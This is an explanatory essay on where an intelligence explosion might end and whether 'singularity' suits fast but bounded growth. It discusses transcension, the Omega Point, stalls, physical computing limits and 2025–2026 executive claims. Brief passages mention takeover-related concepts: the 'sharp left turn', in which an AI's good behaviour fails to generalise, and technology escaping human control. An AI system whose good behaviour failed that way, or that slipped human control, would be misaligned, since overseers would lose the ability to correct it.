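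Smart bases this on a trend he sees in the history of the universe. The most complex systems of each era have occupied smaller and smaller regions, from galaxies to habitable planets, then to the thin layer of life on a planet's surface, then to cities, and perhaps soon to computers. Life has also spread outwards, as when sea creatures colonised the land, but he considers these expansions brief and limited. He compares the inward trend to the growth of an embryo, which follows much the same course in every member of a species. He also suggests that black holes may be ideal places for computing and for civilisations to merge.

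The hypothesis would help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) classes it with older ideas from Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the Russian cosmists, who thought ancient civilisations had turned into something we couldn't perceive. Smart admits today's science may be unable to prove his hypothesis, but he proposes tests. Radio signals leaking from a young civilisation should reliably stop as it turns inward. The 2012 journal version of *The transcension hypothesis* also predicts fewer planets with signs of life in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the oldest civilisations would have been.

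The trend does little to explain why every civilisation would follow it. As *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out, a civilisation could do most of its computing at home and still send cheap probes to nearby stars. Smart's idea explains the Fermi paradox only if there are almost no exceptions. Suppose 10,000 civilisations have existed within reach of us, and each had a 99.9% chance of sending nothing out. The chance that none of them sent anything would be about 1 in 22,000. In his subtitle, Smart says that advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe, but when he restated the idea in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he wrote that they "may be developmentally-fated" to turn inward.

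Black holes would also be difficult to live in. According to general relativity, anything that falls into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy reaches the black hole's centre within about a minute by its own clock. A civilisation would therefore have to stay just outside. Its clocks would run more slowly than clocks far away, so it would see the future of the universe sooner but have less time to think in the meantime.

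A related idea is aestivation, in which civilisations wait for the universe to cool before doing most of their computing. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so the same energy can erase ten times as many bits at a tenth of the temperature. Critics have objected that the thermodynamic argument is wrong and that waiting wastes opportunities. Aestivation wouldn't be an endpoint, because more computing would follow the wait.

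### The Omega Point

Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory is the only one of these proposals with a literal infinity. In it, life uses the energy of a collapsing universe to think faster and faster, so that it has infinitely many thoughts in the finite time before the universe ends. The speed explosion likewise fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time.

A collapsing universe avoids one objection to the speed explosion, because Lloyd's limit on computing speed would rise during the collapse. The limit is proportional to energy, and radiation gains energy as space shrinks. But if the universe contained only radiation and shrank evenly, its energy would grow in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time left. The operations allowed before the end would then add up to a finite total. To perform infinitely many, the minds would need a better source of energy, such as a collapse that happens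 faster in some directions than in others.

The bigger problem is that the universe shows no sign of collapsing. In 1998, astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that its expansion is speeding up. If that continues, there will be no final collapse and no Omega Point. Some recent measurements hint that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, is getting weaker. But that wouldn't necessarily cause a collapse, because the universe could keep expanding forever at a slower rate.

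### Stalling early

An explosion could also stall well below any maximum, perhaps because its computers or original design can't support further improvement. In some economic models this can't happen, because diminishing returns slow growth but never stop it. Ord attributes this to the models' simple equations, since more flexible ones easily produce a ceiling.

A stall might be far less permanent than the other endpoints. An obstacle that stops one line of machines might not stop another with a different design, and people or rival machines could restart growth by finding a way around it. A stall would be an endpoint only if everyone stayed stuck, though not necessarily at the same level. One group of machines might stop slightly above human ability and another far beyond it.

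Assuming that all of these machines are perfectly rational would lead to bad predictions about them. In chess, two perfect players would get the same result every time they played the same colours, so neither would gain from a faster computer. Either of two strong but imperfect programs would gain a lot from one, because the program that looks further ahead will often win. Someone who assumed perfect rationality would therefore miss a reason for machines to fight over computing power.

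Perfect reasoners with unlimited computing could also break most of the codes in use today by trying every key, so they would find it much harder to keep secrets from each other. Real machines could keep secrets easily, because even a quantum computer searching blindly for a 512-bit key would need about 10^77 steps, which would take Lloyd's one-kilogram computer billions of billions of years. Bostrom thinks cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control, so a forecaster who assumed that machines could break all these codes would overestimate the chance of such a singleton.

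The prospects for peace would also be different. Suppose two agents want resources worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a war over them, whether or not it won. If both correctly judge their chances of winning to be equal, each expects 30 from fighting, so both should prefer an equal split. But if each wrongly thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 55. No division can give both that much, so they may fight, even though war leaves them with a total of only 60.

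### How the endpoints compare

The table includes Hutter's society of AIXIs. The last column gives what each outcome requires or assumes about competition.

| Endpoint | Number of agents | Is intelligence at its maximum? | Does change continue? | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of AIXIs | Many | As close as computing power allows | Yes, but behaviour may become stable | Lasts, and rewards intelligence |
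| Singleton | One at the top, perhaps many below | Not necessarily | As far as the singleton allows | Ends at the highest level |
| Monistic world | One, or a society that acts as one | Unclear, since Hutter wants a new definition | Possibly | Absent or strictly controlled |
| Collective intelligence | Many limited minds | There may be no single maximum | Yes | Continues within shared institutions |
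| Technological maturity | One or many | Nearly, for each unit of matter | Expansion does, but invention almost stops | No assumption |
| Transcension | Many civilisations, which may merge | Moving towards physical limits | Yes, out of our sight | Doesn't favour civilisations that expand |
| Omega Point | One or many | No maximum, as information becomes infinite | Endlessly, for the minds inside | Doesn't stop life from using the collapse |
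| Early stall | One or many | No | Little, unless someone removes the obstacle | Fails to get anyone past the obstacle |

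## Does the word "singularity" fit growth that is fast but bounded?

Growth that is fast but bounded counts as a singularity in some of the word's established senses, but not in the strict one, which requires something to become infinite. Defenders of the word argue that it was never meant to imply infinite growth. Critics reply that readers keep taking it that way, and that clearer terms exist. Many AI safety researchers have switched to "intelligence explosion", but in 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that "the singularity" had arrived or was close, mostly without defining it.

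### Testing the nine meanings

If the speed explosion has a minimum generation time of one month, a computer that starts at the brain's 10^16 operations per second reaches Lloyd's limit for one kilogram after 115 doublings, in about 13 years. The first five doublings come faster and faster, the rest take a month each, and then growth stops. The table shows whether this growth fits each of the nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg lists.

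| Meaning | Does the climb meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yes | Speed grows exponentially or faster until it nears the ceiling |
| Self-improving technology | Yes | Each faster computer helps to design the next one |
| Intelligence explosion | Depends on the observer | Outsiders see superhuman results, but insiders who all speed up together see nobody getting smarter |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Depends on the observer | A human-level mind running a million times faster looks superintelligent only from outside |
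| Prediction horizon | Depends on the observer | Ten doublings ahead is ten months for outsiders and far longer for insiders |
| Phase transition | Depends on who is in charge afterwards | The growth curve doesn't determine whether machines replace people |
| Complexity disaster | No | A physical limit ends the growth, not a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Yes, in about year 13 | The curve is steepest at half the ceiling and then flattens |
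| Infinite progress | No | 115 doublings multiply speed by about 4 × 10^34, which is finite |

The conclusions about intelligence would change if the machines used some of their extra speed to find better algorithms. Insiders could then confirm the improvement by comparing themselves with old copies, and both meanings would apply for everyone.

The prediction horizon would still depend on the observer. If everyone can foresee ten doublings, outsiders soon see only ten months ahead. But after the tenth doubling, insiders experience a month as 85 years, so with the same foresight they have many lifetimes to prepare.

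If the singularity is the inflexion point, where growth starts to slow, its date depends on whether growth is measured in percentage or absolute terms. The percentage growth rate stops rising at month 46.5, when speed is only 32 times its starting value. In absolute terms, the curve keeps getting steeper for another nine years, because each doubling still adds more than the last.

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Theodore Modis (2011) argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve, and that growth starts to look explosive between about 10% and 13% of the ceiling. The upper figure is the point where an exponential is already 15% above the S-curve, a gap that is difficult to overlook. If he is right, anything that already looks explosive can grow only by another factor of about eight to ten.

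The rule fails badly for the 13-year climb. By the fifth doubling, computing speed has doubled twice within five months, which most people would call explosive. Modis's rule would then put the ceiling at roughly 250 to 320 times the starting speed, but the actual ceiling is 4 × 10^34 times. People mostly notice proportional change, so a steady exponential looks much the same from every point and has no natural place where it begins to look explosive. Modis has good reason to expect growth to level off, but we can't infer from that how close the ceiling is.

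### The case for the word

Chalmers wrote that if speed and intelligence rose only to their physical limits, the process might not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but the name would be "not altogether inappropriate". He endorsed the name more strongly for the infinite version, which he thought "would truly deserve the name".

His reason was that the two processes would be similar, and in one respect they would be. With the one-month minimum, computers become a million times faster only a little over a year later than in the infinite version. Up to that speed, this delay is the only difference people living through it would notice between a strict singularity and no singularity.

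Hutter reserves the word "singularity" for an infinite change, but he accepts a planet turned into the best possible computers as a reasonable approximation. If engineering problems stopped the process well before that, he would call the result a phase transition, like the earlier jumps in economic growth that Robin Hanson described, or something "even less spectacular".

Hanson's figures, which Hutter quotes, show that pace alone can't separate the two. The economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Those are speed-ups of about 280 and 60 times. In the 13-year climb, the doubling time falls from 24 months to one, a speed-up of only 24 times. But the climb goes much further. Its 115 doublings would take more than 1,700 years at one every 15 years. The comparison is loose, because economic output and computing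 speed are different quantities. On Hutter's usage, then, two processes could run at the same speed for years and only the one that went on long enough would be close to a singularity, though nobody could tell at the time which one it was.

Another defence of the word draws on how scientists treat infinities in their models. In the passage that Sandberg quotes, Johansen and Sornette compare the date when a model's growth becomes infinite to a critical point in a phase transition. At a fluid's critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, compressibility is infinite in theory, but only for an infinitely large sample. In a real sample, it peaks at a high but finite value. Physicists still call the critical point a singularity because the infinity in the idealised theory correctly marks where something drastic happens in the real fluid.

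In the 13-year climb, this reading is nearly right about timing. A curve fitted to the first few doublings would predict infinite speed at month 48, only six weeks after the change of regime at month 46.5, when doublings stop getting shorter. In this model, the gap is always less than twice the minimum generation time. But the curve doesn't show where the ceiling is. Ord points out that a hyperbola can stop fitting early in time and still have fitted over a large range of capability. Here it stops fitting when speed is 32 times its starting value, with 110 doublings still to come.

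The world's population stopped following its hyperbolic trend more than half a century before the date when that trend would have reached infinity. The date showed that the trend couldn't last, which we would have known anyway, but it was a poor guide to when the trend would end.

Defenders can also point out that many people who use the word have never had infinity in mind. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that his metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole rather than to a point of infinity. It is difficult to see past the horizon from outside, and he deliberately wrote "difficult" rather than "impossible". Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis, doesn't build infinity into it either. Following Amnon Eden and colleagues (2012), he defines such a hypothesis by three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will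 accelerate, and the claim that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. The 13-year climb satisfies the first two parts, and it's hard to imagine that history would carry on undisturbed.

A black hole's horizon is different from the singularity at its centre, so one could object that Kurzweil picked the wrong part. But the horizon is itself a coordinate singularity, which matches a prediction horizon surprisingly well, since outsiders can't see past a prediction horizon even though insiders find nothing special there.

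### The case against

Sandberg's practical objection is that the word has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and therefore to ignore the whole idea as unphysical. A critic who proves that intelligence can't become infinite is right, but the proof doesn't rule out the 13-year climb. Treating it as a refutation is the critic's mistake, but a name that regularly causes that mistake isn't a good one.

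In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten asked whether the singularity could be a literal one. Machine intelligence would have to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that. He added that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially, and that even ordinary super-exponential growth isn't enough for a literal singularity. He left open what the singularity is, if not a literal one.

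Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments below the post. He wrote that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but he was interested in whether technology leaves room for growth of 10% or 100% a year. He thought most people would call a very large rise in growth rates a singularity.

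Christiano is right about the history, and Felten's claim that almost nothing grows this way is too strong. But both agree that nothing will become infinite, so their remaining disagreement is about what the word "singularity" should cover. Christiano is also only giving his impression of what most people would call a singularity. The 13-year climb easily meets his standard, since doubling every month is growth of about 400,000% a year.

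*The Singularity is Nonsense* argues that technological progress is exponential, and that an exponential curve has no singular point because its dates differ only in scale. This is correct for most of the growth. Once each doubling takes a month, the 20th is just like the 90th. But the objection doesn't apply to the first four years, when the doubling time is falling, or to the end, when growth stops. The growth therefore has special moments, but they are nine years apart, and it isn't obvious which of them should be called the singularity.

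Hutter's proposed endpoint has a related problem. His article aims to consider intelligences "right at the singularity", and it describes the society of AIXIs as right at the edge of an intelligence singularity. But a singularity is a moment, so it can't be a lasting endpoint. Even in a speed explosion with no minimum generation time, insiders never reach the singularity, so no society could live there. If growth is bounded, the society can exist for as long as its energy lasts, but no strict singularity has occurred. A settled society of maximally intelligent agents would come after the rapid growth, as an industrial economy comes after an industrial revolution.

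Some people use "singularity" for a whole period, as when they say that we are "in" it. The proposal still fails with that usage, because the period would be the 13 years of the climb and the plateau would come after it.

Ord observes that futurists use "singularity" for various pivotal moments in the future of technology, "often with an almost mystical undertone". He uses it only for a vertical asymptote in a mathematical model, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. Nick Bostrom gave up the word in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) because people had used it in so many senses and it had taken on an air of techno-utopian prophecy. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, treat "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms but use the second term to state their main claims.

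### Would another name be better?

According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, AI alignment researchers no longer use "singularity" much because people have used it inconsistently. The site lists several alternative terms.

- "Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" describe how sudden the transition to superintelligence is. By Vinge's standard, the 13-year climb is soft.
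- "FOOM" means roughly the same as "hard takeoff" and is associated with a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Both expected very fast change. Yudkowsky thought it would be sudden and start in one place, while Hanson expected it to be more gradual and spread out.
- A "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's term for an AI system that quickly learns to apply its abilities in many new areas, while its good behaviour fails to carry over. It doesn't need recursive self-improvement.

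These terms describe how change begins or what goes wrong, but not where the change ends. Combining them can also confuse newcomers. Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" yet thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, because he expects growth to be gradual at first and extremely fast later.

"Intelligence explosion" suits bounded growth better than "singularity" does, because real explosions are bounded. In an atomic bomb, the number of splitting atoms doubles roughly every hundred-millionth of a second. After about 80 doublings, the bomb blows itself apart and the reaction stops. The explosion changes the landscape, but people understand that the energy it releases is finite.

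"Intelligence" is the less accurate word in "intelligence explosion". Ord prefers "labour explosion" for models in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, and the 13-year climb is, strictly, only a speed explosion. "Intelligence explosion" also leaves out Vinge's main idea, that we can't foresee what would follow, and a defender of "singularity" could object to that. But "prediction horizon" expresses the idea directly, without suggesting that anything becomes infinite.

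### How people used the words in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay titled *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Altman describes the singularity as happening bit by bit, along one smooth exponential curve. He also wrote that AI tools were helping people build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with no human involved. These claims require only accelerating change and self-improving technology, so they would still hold if the exponential growth later levelled off.

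The event horizon is harder to interpret. Kurzweil uses it for the point beyond which outsiders can't see well. Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Bostrom has used it for a point of no return that nobody notices. In remarks in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared it to gliding over the edge of a black hole, after which you are cut off from the rest of the universe, though "everything still seems the same as before". Hutter had complicated the idea of a point of no return in 2012 by noting that a spaceship near a black hole might be able to escape in principle but be doomed in practice because its engines are too weak. He suggested that a society might likewise be free to stop AI research and still be unable to do it.

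Altman's claim would be very hard to check on Bostrom's reading but much easier on Fortune's, because one can look at who does the research.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi objected more to "gentle" than to "singularity". He thought Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

Stronger claims followed in 2026, which Shivam lists in *AI singularity explained*. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk posted on 22 July that "we are in the Singularity", and three days later Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Hassabis's claim is the mildest, because "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead. The Week reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as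 "made up".

Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives he was answering had defined the word, as far as he knew. He tried several definitions himself. If it means technology has escaped human control, he argued, we haven't reached it, because people can still switch the systems off. If it means humans have merged with machines, one of Kurzweil's senses, that hasn't happened either. He also denied that we can no longer look ahead, or that any machine far surpasses all human experts, as Good's argument requires.

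A defender of Altman could argue that "singularity" just means self-improving technology, but that definition is too broad. AI systems were certainly helping to build AI by then. The GovAI summary discussed below cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so by that definition we were already in the singularity in the 1980s.

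The Week describes Altman's singularity as an "inflection point" at which people can no longer keep up. In everyday speech, that means the point where growth takes off, but a mathematician could read it as the point where growth begins to slow, which is also what Modis means by "singularity".

Anthropic's wording was more modest. According to InternetUA's *Технологічна сингулярність вже поруч* (2026), the company describes AI development as exponential and reserves the term full recursive self-improvement for a system that creates increasingly capable successors with minimal human involvement. This definition requires a feedback loop but not infinite growth. The industry had not built such a system by August, because people still set the research goals, checked the results and ran the infrastructure.

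In September 2026, 22 authors, including Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on what could happen if AI takes over AI research. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, doesn't contain the word "singularity". It defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The paper argues that only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI, while automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

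Their definition, unlike Good's and Hutter's, is about the pace of progress and doesn't require machines to end up far above the human level. They think superintelligent systems might follow quickly, but years of progress packed into months would count as an explosion even if growth then stopped at a modest level. The 13-year climb meets the definition early, if doublings of computing speed stand in for AI progress. Its third doubling takes six months instead of two years, and later ones take a month.

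The paper's numbers are also finite. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports the paper's estimate that, if nothing got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's research would take about five weeks. The researchers don't think the explosion has begun, but they believe the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

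One thing they mention that could slow growth is that training a large model takes three months or more. If that were a permanent minimum for each generation, Ord's theorem would rule out a strict singularity. At one doubling per generation, reaching Lloyd's limit would take about 31 years instead of 13. The growth would still be an intelligence explosion by their definition, because its doubling time would fall from two years to three months.
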